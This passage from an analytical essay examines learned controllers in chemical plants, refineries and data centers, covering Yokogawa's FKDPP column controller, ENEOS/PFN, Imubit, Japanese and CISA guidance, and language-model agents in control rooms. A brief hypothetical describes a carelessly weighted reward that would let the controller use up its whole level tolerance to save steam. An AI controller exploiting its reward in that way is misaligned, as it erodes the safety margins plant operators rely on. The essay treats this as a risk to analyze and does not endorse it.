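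The paper does not explain why a person had to re-enable the controller, but there are good reasons for it. Just after a handback, BCOOLER has the same networks and constraints as before, and probably the same faulty reading if there was one, so an automatic return would likely repeat the mistake. Repeated switching could also start and stop chillers too often. A person can look for causes outside the software, such as a technician's visit that morning.

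Ali and colleagues chose a different rule for their hotel controller. The controller automatically loses active status when its measured rate of violations reaches 60 percent, and can regain it after at least five hours if the predicted rate is below 40 percent. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, and no operator has to be present. But the controller could become active again even if no one has found out what went wrong. Its other protections are simpler and don't use machine learning. For example, no command can move a valve by more than 10 percentage points in five minutes.

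When BCOOLER did produce an action but it turned out badly, the automatic handback had the same weakness as Google's. It happened only after a reading had passed its limit, and only if the sensors showed this. Luo and colleagues reported that the plant sometimes "kicked out" BCOOLER, but not how often. The fallback therefore did take over during the trials, but nobody outside the project can tell how much of the good result depended on it.

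The trial schedule also made the conventional system a more reliable backup than it would be in ordinary use. That system ran each plant every other day, so a fault in it would soon show, and the operators stayed used to working with it. If a learned controller ran a plant permanently, the conventional system might sit idle for months and get its first real test in an emergency.

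## Reinforcement learning on a distillation column in Japan, 2020 to 2026

In January 2022, a reinforcement-learning program began directly setting two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. BCOOLER, by contrast, chose settings for chillers and pumps that conventional controls then carried out. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable hydrocarbon used to make synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the program. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold its rubber business, which became ENEOS Materials, to the ENEOS group.

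Nearly all the public evidence about the project comes from these companies. A Yokogawa vice president wrote one of the trade-press articles, and Yokogawa sponsored another.

### Two valves and a variable supply of heat

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so small disturbances in the column can spoil the product. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day, to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

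The waste heat came from other processes in varying amounts, and a boiler made up any shortfall, at a cost. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that rain and daily temperature swings also changed conditions in the column. More heat boils off more liquid and lowers the liquid level, so every change in the heat supply also disturbed the level.

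Perrow used this kind of heat recovery to explain why chemical plants are complex. If the unit that supplies the heat falters, the liquid level in the column may rise even though nothing is wrong with the column, and an operator may look for the cause in the wrong place.

The production team had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's control system and with advanced process control. Yokogawa (2022) argued that PID controllers handle several simultaneous outside disturbances poorly, and that advanced process control is poorly suited to rapid vaporization and large changes in raw materials. The companies' accounts include no comparison with a newly designed predictive controller, so it is unclear whether the column needed reinforcement learning or only a better model.

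The task was difficult for conventional controllers but slow enough for people to manage with one adjustment every 15 minutes, which in Perrow's terms means fairly loose coupling. According to Chemical Processing, the column already made good product most of the time. Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company deliberately left alone the loops that PID or advanced process control already ran well. So the choice of task probably explains part of the good record. The task still carried risk, since a column that overfills can cause a disaster, as at Texas City.

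### How FKDPP learns from few trials

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Yokogawa later also used it at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Reinforcement learning often takes an enormous number of trials, but FKDPP takes about 30, according to *Chemical Processing*.

Dynamic policy programming, the core of the algorithm, limits how much the policy changes after each batch of data. The policy gives every possible action a probability. In simplified form, the update is

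new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(η · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated total of future rewards after action *a* in state *s*, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that opening a valve and closing it start out equally likely, and that one trial makes opening look better by 2 points of reward. With η at 0.1, the probability of opening rises only to 55 percent, whereas a program that always takes the action with the best estimate would open the valve every time. If ten trials in a row agree, the probability reaches 88 percent, and if one trial is misleading, others soon outweigh it. The program can therefore learn from a few noisy trials without changing its policy abruptly.

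The kernel measures how similar two states are. The program uses it to estimate the value of a new state from similar ones it has already visited, so each sample also informs its estimates for neighboring conditions. The estimates become unreliable when the data contain no similar states, a weakness that FKDPP shares with the neural networks of the 1990s.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm breaks a joint decision into smaller ones. Ten valves with five moves each have almost 10 million combinations (5¹⁰), but only 50 individual moves. Two such valves have only 25 combinations, so breaking up the decision probably mattered little at Yokkaichi. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant, where it learned a stable policy without a prior model of the process.

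An experiment with water tanks gives the clearest public picture of the method at work. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used FKDPP's predecessor, which lacked the factorial part. Water ran down through three tanks, and the program had to hold the lowest one at 30 percent full by adjusting a valve above the highest. Every two seconds it could leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. The reward was

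R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

which is 3 at the target level, 2 when the tank is 20 percent full and 0 when it is empty. Each trial had 200 moves and began with an empty tank. Thirty trials took about four hours.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings per move | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
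| Learned, four sets of readings per move | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The learned controller failed when it received only one set of readings before each move. It succeeded when it received four, probably because a series of readings shows how fast the levels are changing. It then settled much sooner than the PID controller, but its average was further from the target. The comparison somewhat favored the learned controller, because the researchers had tuned the PID loop by a method from 1942 that tends to make the level overshoot.

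The count of 30 trials understates the work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper on similar algorithms, notes that developers spend much of their time on trial runs to tune the algorithm's own settings.

A reward for the column had to cover more than a level. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, who helped develop FKDPP, called the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning, and credited the column's stable operation to the process knowledge in it. The companies' accounts do not give the formula, but a made-up one shows what is at stake:

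r = −(level error)² − c × (steam used)

If the level error is in percentage points and steam is in tons per hour, saving a ton per hour is worth a 2-point drift in the level when *c* is 4 and a 5-point drift when *c* is 25. Staff at the plant said that the software keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and that they would like to narrow this to 2 percent. If the designers chose *c* carelessly, the program could use up that whole range to save steam because they had rewarded it for doing so.

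### From the simulator to typed-in advice

It is easy to drain a water tank 30 times, but nobody would do that to a working column, so the team built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. FKDPP learned by trial and error in the simulator.

Engineers then tested the policy against past operating records to check whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. The records contain only the column's response to what the operators did. Where the policy would have acted differently, engineers could judge whether the action looked sensible, but they could not see its result. If they could not explain the policy's behavior, or saw no clear energy saving, they went back to training.

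For the next six months, operators read the software's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system. This stage showed how the real column responded to the software's choices, which the simulator and the records could not show. At their usual pace, the operators would have had about 17,000 chances to accept or reject a recommendation in that time.

But the operators also filtered the software's recommendations. If they rejected a strange one, nobody learned what it would have done to the column. The moves that most needed testing may therefore have been tested least before the software took direct control.

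### Japan's guidelines for AI in plants

In March 2021, while the project was under way, Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published the second edition of its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency circulated the new edition to local fire authorities as advice, not as a regulation, in a notice titled *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021).

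Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of JSR were two of the 20 members of the working group that produced the guidelines. The others came from universities, research institutes and rival companies, so the two men were unlikely to have been able to write the rules to suit themselves. Kobuchi also proposed the column project to JSR, and a government subsidy program for industrial safety supported the project. The column became one of the guidelines' worked examples, so its success is not an independent test of them.

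Under the guidelines, a plant decides how reliable a learned component must be based on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether a person would check it first. The reliability levels run from 0 to 1, and higher levels require more thorough work on the data, the model and its maintenance. "Full assessment" in the table means engineers must analyze the plant's safety systems as a whole under the standards for safety instrumented systems. ¥100 million was worth roughly $900,000 at the time.

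| Possible harm from a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | A person confirms the decision | Software only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury that needs medical care, or damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
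| Scratches that people could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the full assessment gives the learned component a safety integrity level of 2 or higher, the engineers have to redesign the system. In layer-of-protection analysis, level 2 starts at a hundredfold reduction in risk, so the Liaison Council does not let a plant rely on machine learning for that much protection.

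Two kinds of conventional safeguard can lower the level required of the software. One is logic that monitors the software's output and limits or overwrites it. If engineers design this logic to the standards for safety systems and it runs all the time, the required level drops by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The other is equipment, such as an interlock, that protects the plant whatever the software does. If it reliably prevents injury and direct damage, the required level can fall to 0.

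The second rule makes sense, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on the independent equipment. The guidelines cover only the risk from a learned component's misjudgments. They leave out hardware failures, other software and the operators' procedures, and they assess each learned component separately. A system accident, as Perrow defines it, arises from interactions among such things. The Liaison Council itself warned that following the guidelines alone cannot make a whole plant safe.

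The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the butadiene column as an example. Yokogawa and JSR limited the software's output to the equipment's safe operating range and tested the software on a year of plant data. But the example covers only the advice stage, in which the operator decided what to do. Direct control belongs in the first column of the table, which requires a full assessment if ¥5 million in damage is even possible, unless independent equipment rules that damage out.

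Another example in the same summary, from the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, does cover direct control. It requires the software to indicate when conditions are outside the range it was trained on. The butadiene example has no such requirement, and the companies' later accounts of direct control do not mention one.

In the interviews behind the guidelines, one plant owner said that companies would give AI only non-critical equipment until someone had properly assessed its reliability. If that attitude was common, the early record of learned control comes mostly from places where failure would have done little damage, which may help explain why there have been no known disasters.

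### Thirty-five days, then four years

The software took direct control of the column on January 17, 2022. It set the valves without a PID loop in between, as people had previously done by hand. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its output, the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

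Even so, two valves can each be within their permitted range and still let a column slowly fill. The remaining protection depends on alarms and trips, and on whether these have their own level sensors, which the companies do not specify in their accounts.

The companies had required in advance that the software run the column for at least 30 days. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Operators never took over, and all the product met its specifications. Yokogawa called this a world first, based on its own survey of AI that directly changes valve positions and similar outputs in chemical plants. The claim depends on that definition, because Pavilion's neural networks had helped control chemical plants since the 1990s.

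The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the software, and reported a 40 percent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. In September 2026, Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the software had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

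The 40 percent reduction is in the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, not in the whole plant's energy use, and the companies gave no tonnages. If waste heat had supplied 70 percent of the column's heat and steam the other 30 percent, the reduction would cut steam's contribution to 18 percent of the original total. Waste heat would then have to supply 82 percent if the column needed the same total. That saving would be valuable, but it would require only about a sixth more waste heat. The test also lacked the alternating days that made the BCOOLER trials convincing, so changes in production or in the supply of waste heat could account for some of the difference.

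In this example, the saving also ties the column more closely to the rest of the plant. If the unit that supplies the waste heat suddenly stopped, the boiler would have to replace 82 percent of the column's heat instead of 70 percent. BCOOLER had similarly removed an unplanned margin.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened to the software during the shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, describes a new and more stable version that started in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, the four-year record covers at least two versions, and the first ran the column directly for only 35 days. The Japanese guidelines recommend updating such a model whenever the equipment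 or operating procedures change, so being able to keep an old one is a doubtful advantage.

A record without failures can also be put into numbers. If failures happen at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5 percent when

λ = 3 / T

Thirty-five days without a failure are therefore compatible with an average of one failure every 12 days, and four years without a failure are compatible with one every 16 months. Engineers commonly assume that an ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years. It would take 30 years of operation without a failure on one column, or fewer years on many similar columns, to show with the same confidence that the learned controller is as reliable.

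### The operators who asked permission

During the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. The team member told Yokogawa that the operators were nervous because the software used the valves in ways they had not thought of. The companies report no manual takeover during the run, so the operators evidently left the AI running each time.

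The calls are good evidence that people were paying attention, but they are less reassuring about the override. The operators could stop the software, yet they did not feel free to do so on their own judgment. Stopping it before the thirtieth day would also have spoiled the test, and everyone would have known who did it. Because some operators had wanted to take over, "no manual takeover" is weaker evidence than it first appears.

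Judging by the published results, the operators' fears were mistaken and the unfamiliar moves worked. The moves may have looked strange partly because the software can adjust both valves at once, which staff said a person cannot do. But the operators could not have known at the time that the moves were sound. A column that people used to adjust every 15 minutes probably leaves time for a phone call. A faster process might not, and Perrow argued that in complex systems the people closest to the equipment need the authority to act. The BCOOLER trials had a better rule, which let either team switch the software off without asking the other.

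The staff now feel comfortable with the software, and one of them put its reliability at 100 percent. The Liaison Council had written that machine learning cannot reach 100 percent accuracy even in principle. Trust based on four good years is reasonable and prevents needless interruptions, but it also makes operators less likely to call someone or turn the software off when a strange move really is a mistake.

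Staff also told Yokogawa that they had never worried about the project, because the plant has safety instruments and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But for these two valves, normal operation meant a person adjusting them by hand. Automatic rules took over from the learned controller at Google's data centers and in the BCOOLER trials, whereas Yokkaichi falls back on the operators' own skill, which Bainbridge would expect to fade after four years of watching the AI. Masutani has cited the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for adopting AI, so the people who knew the valves best may also be leaving. The companies do not mention regular practice at manual control in their accounts, though operators could presumably train on the simulator used to train the software.

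## Learned control of whole process units, 2023 to 2026

The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves on one column. In 2023 companies began using similar software to control whole process units with hundreds of sensors, and by 2025 a refinery in Utah was using it on several units. A controller that covers a whole unit can coordinate adjustments that separate loops would make independently, but one mistake can also affect more equipment. Most of the evidence still comes from suppliers and their customers, who have reasons to report success.

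### From nine valves to thirteen at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, a Japanese oil refiner, and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, have developed automatic plant operation together since 2018. Their software, a separate project from Yokogawa's, now runs two units at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. The first was a butadiene extraction unit, where the software completed a two-day trial in 2021 and started continuous operation in January 2023. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), the software makes predictions from 363 sensors, monitors 13 factors such as temperature, pressure and product condition, and adjusts nine valves at once.

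In January 2024 the companies also put the atmospheric distillation unit, which makes the refinery's first separation of crude oil into lighter and heavier parts, under the software's control. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) lists 930 sensors, 24 key factors and 13 valves. The software also keeps the unit steady when the refinery switches crude oils, which disturbs temperatures and flows throughout the column because crудes contain different proportions of light and heavy material. Handling these disturbances is harder than holding one liquid level, which suggests that companies don't give learned software only easy jobs.

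The size of the controller matters for Perrow's theory. A PID loop usually reads one sensor and moves one valve, so 13 loops have 13 direct paths from a reading to a valve. A controller that could use all 930 readings for every valve would have

930 × 13 = 12,090

Most of those paths probably have little effect, and a large set of sensors can help expose a faulty sensor. But a fault in an influential sensor could move several valves together. Operators would see different parts of the column change at once, with no obvious common cause. Perrow listed such shared connections as a mark of complex systems.

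Preferred Networks reported that the software was more stable and efficient than manual operation, and published graphs of it keeping an important value near its target. The company gave no figures for savings, operator takeovers or the number of crude-oil switches. The two companies' example in the Japanese guidelines requires controllers to indicate when conditions are outside their training range, but the announcements include no information on whether these controllers do so.

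They also don't describe what the operators still do. Presumably people choose the crude and the throughput, respond to alarms, and handle startups and shutdowns. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites the falling number of experienced operators as a reason for the project and says the crude unit demands especially high skill. So if the software stops, less experienced people may have to take over 13 valves on one of the refinery's most difficult units.

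### Coordinated agents at Fadhili

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa divided control of the acid gas removal unit among several learned controllers, which it calls agents. In a typical unit, a solution of amines, which are ammonia-like chemicals, absorbs carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulfide from natural gas in one column. Steam heats the solution in a second column to drive off those gases, and the solution then returns to the first. On its way back, the hot solution usually warms the solution heading to the second column, which is the kind of heat reuse in Perrow's example.

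The agents use FKDPP, the learning algorithm used at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2025) trained them in a simulator, checked their reliability, and introduced them section by section in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so they could rely on its safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact.

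*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes Yokogawa's usual arrangement, in which the learned controller runs on a separate station and exchanges data with the distributed control system over a standard industrial connection. A fault in the station therefore need not stop the conventional system. The simulator is built from two years of plant records, so it may be unreliable in conditions that did not occur in those years.

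Yokogawa, the vendor, reported initial results from Fadhili of 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less power, steadier operation and much less manual intervention. It announced these figures while the detailed evaluation was still under way. An Aramco senior vice president welcomed the project in the same announcement but gave no separate measurements. In April 2026, Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeated the figures and still described the evaluation as unfinished.

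Yokogawa has not published how the agents coordinate or what happens when only one of them stops. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that one agent cuts the amine flow by 10 percent and another cuts the steam by 10 percent. Each liter of amine still gets as much steam as before:

0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1

Suppose a fault returns the amine flow to its old value while the other agent holds the steam at 90 percent. Each liter of solution then gets 10 percent less steam, so it may return with acid gas still in it and absorb less on the next pass. The fallback for the amine flow would have upset the unit even though it worked as designed. Engineers can prevent this by making linked agents fall back together, or by testing every combination of active and inactive agents, which means four combinations for two agents and 64 for six.

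### Neural optimizers in American refineries

Imubit sells neural optimizers to refineries in the United States. Intelligent CIO's *Imubit launches Optimizing Brain Solution* names Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair and Citgo among the companies that have described using Imubit's products. The fullest account comes from Big West Oil, which processes about 36,000 barrels a day near Salt Lake City. Travis Legrande, a technical specialist at Big West, wrote it with Mitchell McCloud of Imubit for the refining magazine PTQ (2025), so it is partly an operator's own account but hardly independent of the vendor.

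The developers first estimate values that the plant cannot measure continuously, such as a product property that a laboratory tests only now and then. They train a neural network on years of plant history to act as a simulator. A reinforcement-learning controller then practices in the simulator hundreds of thousands of times and learns to raise profit within limits users set. The finished controller runs on site, isolated from a copy in the cloud that engineers use for experiments.

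Big West first had to change how it stored its data, because compression hid relationships that the network needed to learn. Legrande and McCloud also warned that a model can't learn the effect of a setpoint that the plant has never changed, the same problem BCOOLER's developers encountered.

In a vendor's account, *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026) reports that the model takes in the previous one to two hours of readings and the controller produces new setpoints every few minutes. The controller is supervisory because it sends these setpoints to the refinery's advanced process control or distributed control system. Pavilion's neural networks did similar work in the 1990s, but a conventional optimizer calculated the moves.

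Operators can change the controller's constraints and how large its moves may be, according to Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*. Engineers decide how far operators may change each constraint, and which constraints take priority when the controller can't satisfy them all. Operators can therefore respond to unusual conditions during a shift, but they can't remove a limit entirely.

Operators can also switch the controller off. Imubit says that the controller's value depends on how much operators trust its moves, because they won't leave it on if they distrust it. Big West therefore started with a fairly simple model whose moves the operators could understand.

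Imubit does not explain what happens to the setpoints after an operator switches the controller off. The conventional control system presumably keeps running, but it could either hold the last targets or return to safer ones. This matters most when the controller has been running the equipment near a limit.

Big West's debutanizer, which separates lighter material from gasoline, is a column of that kind. It was too small for its job and ran almost constantly near flooding, the point where rising vapor keeps liquid from draining down the column and the separation breaks down. Operators used to adjust one setting and wait a few hours for the result before adjusting another. The learned controller adjusts the heat at the bottom and the temperature near the top together, and Legrande and McCloud credit it with 2 percent more throughput.

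If the conventional system keeps the learned controller's last targets after that controller is switched off, the column stays close to flooding without the frequent adjustments that made it practical to run there. The operator then has to move it away from the limit by hand, perhaps while dealing with whatever prompted the switch-off. Returning the column gradually to more conservative targets would be safer, and the Simplex rule would require the learned controller to leave enough margin for this return.

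### Steadier operation and smaller margins

The best argument for wider learned control is that it prevents disturbances. Before Big West had the optimizer, unpredictable flooding forced operators to adjust the debutanizer often and then spend more time getting its products back within specification. Each upset also affected the units downstream. A steadier crude unit at Kawasaki should give much of the refinery a steadier supply. If steadier operation prevents unplanned shutdowns, it also prevents some of the startups that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered especially hazardous.

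But a company can use that steadiness to increase profit. Big West had kept the flash point of its diesel, the temperature at which its vapor can ignite, 5 to 10°F (3 to 6°C) above the required minimum. It needed this buffer because another column often flooded and the measurements varied. The learned controller made the flash point much steadier, so the staff moved the target 4 to 5°F closer to the minimum, which let them sell more of the material as diesel.

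The table uses the midpoints of those ranges. The standard deviations and the 4°F error are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin above the minimum | 7.5°F | 3°F |
| Standard deviation of the flash point | 3.75°F | 1.5°F |
| Time below the minimum in normal operation | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average margin if the estimate reads 4°F too high | 3.5°F | −1°F |

In normal operation the diesel is no more likely to fall below the minimum than before, because the variation has shrunk along with the margin. But an error in the estimate that the old margin would have absorbed now puts the diesel below the minimum. A margin sized for everyday variation leaves less room for the unexpected combinations of faults in a system accident.

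A bad batch of diesel would probably have commercial consequences, because laboratory tests should catch it and a low flash point doesn't burst a column. Running the debutanizer near flooding is more worrying because it uses up physical slack, but the operators had already been running it near or past that point. The optimizer may well have made this column safer while increasing throughput.

None of these companies has published the number of floods, alarms or emergency shutdowns before and after it installed learned control. Such counts would show whether steadier operation has reduced upsets, or whether plants have fewer small upsets and a few larger ones. Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a developing fault also applies to learned control.

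### Links between units

Big West's debutanizer also limited the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. When the debutanizer reached capacity, the refinery had to run the cracker less intensively. The extra 2 percent of throughput eased that limit. Pipes connected the two units before the refinery installed the controller, but if the refinery uses the new capacity to run the cracker harder, trouble in the debutanizer will reach the cracker sooner.

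Legrande and McCloud describe separate applications for separate units, although they call the installation sitewide, and the refinery's managers still plan to add more applications. In PTQ (2026), Tan proposes a larger step, in which Imubit's software would link the models of catalytic crackers, sulfur-removal units and distillation columns so that agents could balance feed and constraints across a whole site.

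Site-level coordination would add interactions between units. A low reading on one column could change the feed to a distant unit within minutes, even if a storage tank between them would have delayed the physical effect for hours. The operator of the second unit might see the change without knowing its cause. Coordination could also prevent trouble, for example by cutting the feed before a downstream column floods. Separate optimizers, each protecting its own unit, might push the problem onto the next one.

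The Chinese supplier SUPCON is marketing a similar idea. ManufacturingTomorrow's *SUPCON Showcases the Path to Autonomous Operations* (2026) describes AI that sends optimized decisions back to the control system "without manual intervention", but does not name a plant that uses it.

The same models can help train operators. Big West, a small refinery with one site, had found conventional training simulators too expensive and too generic. It built feed changes, cooling failures and other upsets into its offline controllers, and operators competed to get the best economic result. Operators also began to make several small adjustments at once on columns that had no learned controller. This partly answers Bainbridge's concern about fading skill. However, a simulator fitted to plant history is least reliable in the rare upsets that operators most need to practice, and a contest for profit may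 not teach them when to back away from a limit.

### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from the United States and six other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice covers machine learning in general as well as language models, which produce text and can also direct software agents.

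The agencies named both properties in Perrow's theory. They wrote that adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and they listed an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions". They also considered new failure states inevitable when a plant adds AI to its existing control network. They advised checking first whether an established technology would do the job.

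The agencies' firmest warning was that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible but false information. They were less absolute about other AI, warning that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

The agencies advised plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. A strict reading of this advice would discourage the arrangements at Kawasaki, Fadhili and Big West, where the software acts every few minutes without approval. But they also suggested ways to bring a person in at particular points, such as safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors. A plant might let the software move a temperature target by up to 2°F on its own and require approval for anything larger. This is more realistic than requiring approval for hundreds of moves a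 day from an operator, who would soon give it out of habit.

The agencies want plants to be able to return every AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control in case of failure. They advise plants to decide in advance which drops in performance or safety trigger the return, and to include the steps for bypassing the AI in their safety and emergency procedures. They also advise plants to keep operators' manual skills current and to train operators to check the software against other evidence, including their own senses.

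The agencies also recommended sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works for software that gives advice, but it is hard to combine with direct control, because a controller has to send commands in. Big West's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because the controller runs on site and the cloud copy has no connection to it.

Unlike Japan's Liaison Council, CISA and its partners did not set levels of required reliability. They acknowledged that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing. Their advice is a good list of precautions, but it includes no way to test whether a plant has taken enough of them.

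### Language models in the control room

The agencies wrote that language models typically run in a company's business systems, while predictive models run nearer the equipment. Suppliers began to move language models closer to the equipment in 2026, but no company appears to have announced a plant where a language model chooses process settings during operation. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global in April that generative AI could make recommendations from operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". In July Emerson (2026) introduced agents for power and water plants that analyze conditions and recommend actions while operators remain in command.

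Honeywell has come closest. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a product in which a small language model turns a plant's written procedures into instructions software can carry out. Process experts check the instructions before operators can use them. Colin Hams, a manager at Honeywell, stressed that the model does not write instructions while the plant is running, because it can make things up. The model therefore affects the plant only through instructions prepared and checked beforehand.

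This greatly reduces the danger of a sudden invented command, but it also limits the product to situations that someone has foreseen. In a system accident, an instruction that is normally correct may be wrong for the combination of faults that has occurred.

Honeywell's product can act on its own in some cases, such as by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. This addresses a recurring weakness in plant control, since a drifting sensor can stay within its normal range and set off no alarm. But a correct reading may also differ from the calculated value because something unusual is happening. If the software replaced that reading with an estimate based on normal operation, it would hide the first sign of an accident. Operators should therefore still see the original reading, and the plant's safety instrumented system should never use the substitute.

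Honeywell (2026) demonstrated the product at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. It reported that in pilots the product gave warning an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* relays Borouge's statement that the trial took place in live production and indicated a potential 20 percent gain in efficiency. This figure is a projection. Borouge's chief operating officer called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although the Kawasaki butadiene unit had by then run for more than three years. Neither company has listed the actions the software took at Ruwais without an operator.

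Researchers are testing designs that would give language models more control. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, assigned one language-model agent to each control loop and used fixed rules to settle conflicts between agents. For example, if one agent's request is to open a valve to 60 percent and the request from another agent, which protects a limit, is 40, a rule that always takes the lower number sets the valve to 40, whatever reasons the first agent gives. They tested the design on ventilation in a dairy barn, which tolerates errors much better than a chemical plant does. The rules settle conflicts reliably, but they can't correct the result when every agent's request is wrong.

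Checking a proposed action is difficult because a valid command can still be wrong for the plant's current state. *OperAItor* (2026) focuses on this problem and considers checking an action either by observing how the process responds or by having a second language model evaluate it. A second model is convenient where no simulator exists, but it may make the same errors as the first.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests the simulator approach on a simulated distillation column. Before a language model's proposal takes effect, a gate tries it on a copy of the simulation and checks that it leaves enough margin. The paper reports two weaknesses in the gate. It apparently can't detect a disturbance that is just beginning, and it rejects targets exactly on a limit. Refineries often make the most money at those targets, so a company that installed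 such a gate would have a financial reason to loosen it.

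## Data-center cooling with less time to recover, 2022 to 2026

When a learned controller fails, whatever takes over needs time to bring temperatures back under control. Air-cooled data centers usually allow a few minutes. The newest racks (the cabinets that hold servers) produce so much heat that companies cool them with liquid, and their chips can reach their temperature limit within half a minute of losing coolant. Google designed its fallback when air still cooled most servers, so the fallback's record is limited evidence of how it would perform with equipment that heats up this fast.

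### The time available for fallback

Suppose that cooling stops and the temperature rises at a steady rate *r*. Fallback works only if

r × (detection delay + recovery delay) < margin

The detection delay is the time until a person or program notices the problem. The recovery delay is the time from then until the temperature stops rising. The margin is the gap between the starting temperature and the limit.

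For example, if the margin is 6°C and a problem takes 5 minutes to detect and 10 to recover from, a rise of 0.3°C a minute is safe because the temperature rises only 4.5°C in that time. At 6°C a minute, the margin lasts one minute. An operator would barely have time to read the alarm, and software that acts every five minutes would probably not act before the temperature reached the limit. The Simplex architecture has the same requirement, since its trusted controller must take over while recovery is still possible.

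The rate depends on how much heat the equipment produces and how much it can absorb:

r = P / C

Here *P* is the heat that the cooling fails to remove, and *C* is the energy needed to warm the equipment by one degree. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the formula to a 25-kilogram computing module that uses 5 kilowatts. After losing its coolant, the module would warm by 0.4°C a second and use up a 25°C margin in about a minute. The module is designed for space, but the formula also holds on the ground.

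A partial cooling failure leaves much more time to recover than a total one. If a server room would warm by 6°C a minute with no cooling, it warms by only 0.3°C a minute when the remaining equipment still removes 95 percent of the heat.

### Denser racks

The same formula can show roughly how denser computing affects the time available. The table assumes a complete loss of cooling, a 545-kilogram rack, and that each kilogram absorbs as much heat as in the orbital module. The rack weight is the average in an example from *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

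| Power of the rack | Temperature rise | Time to use up 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilowatts | 0.9°C a minute | 7 minutes |
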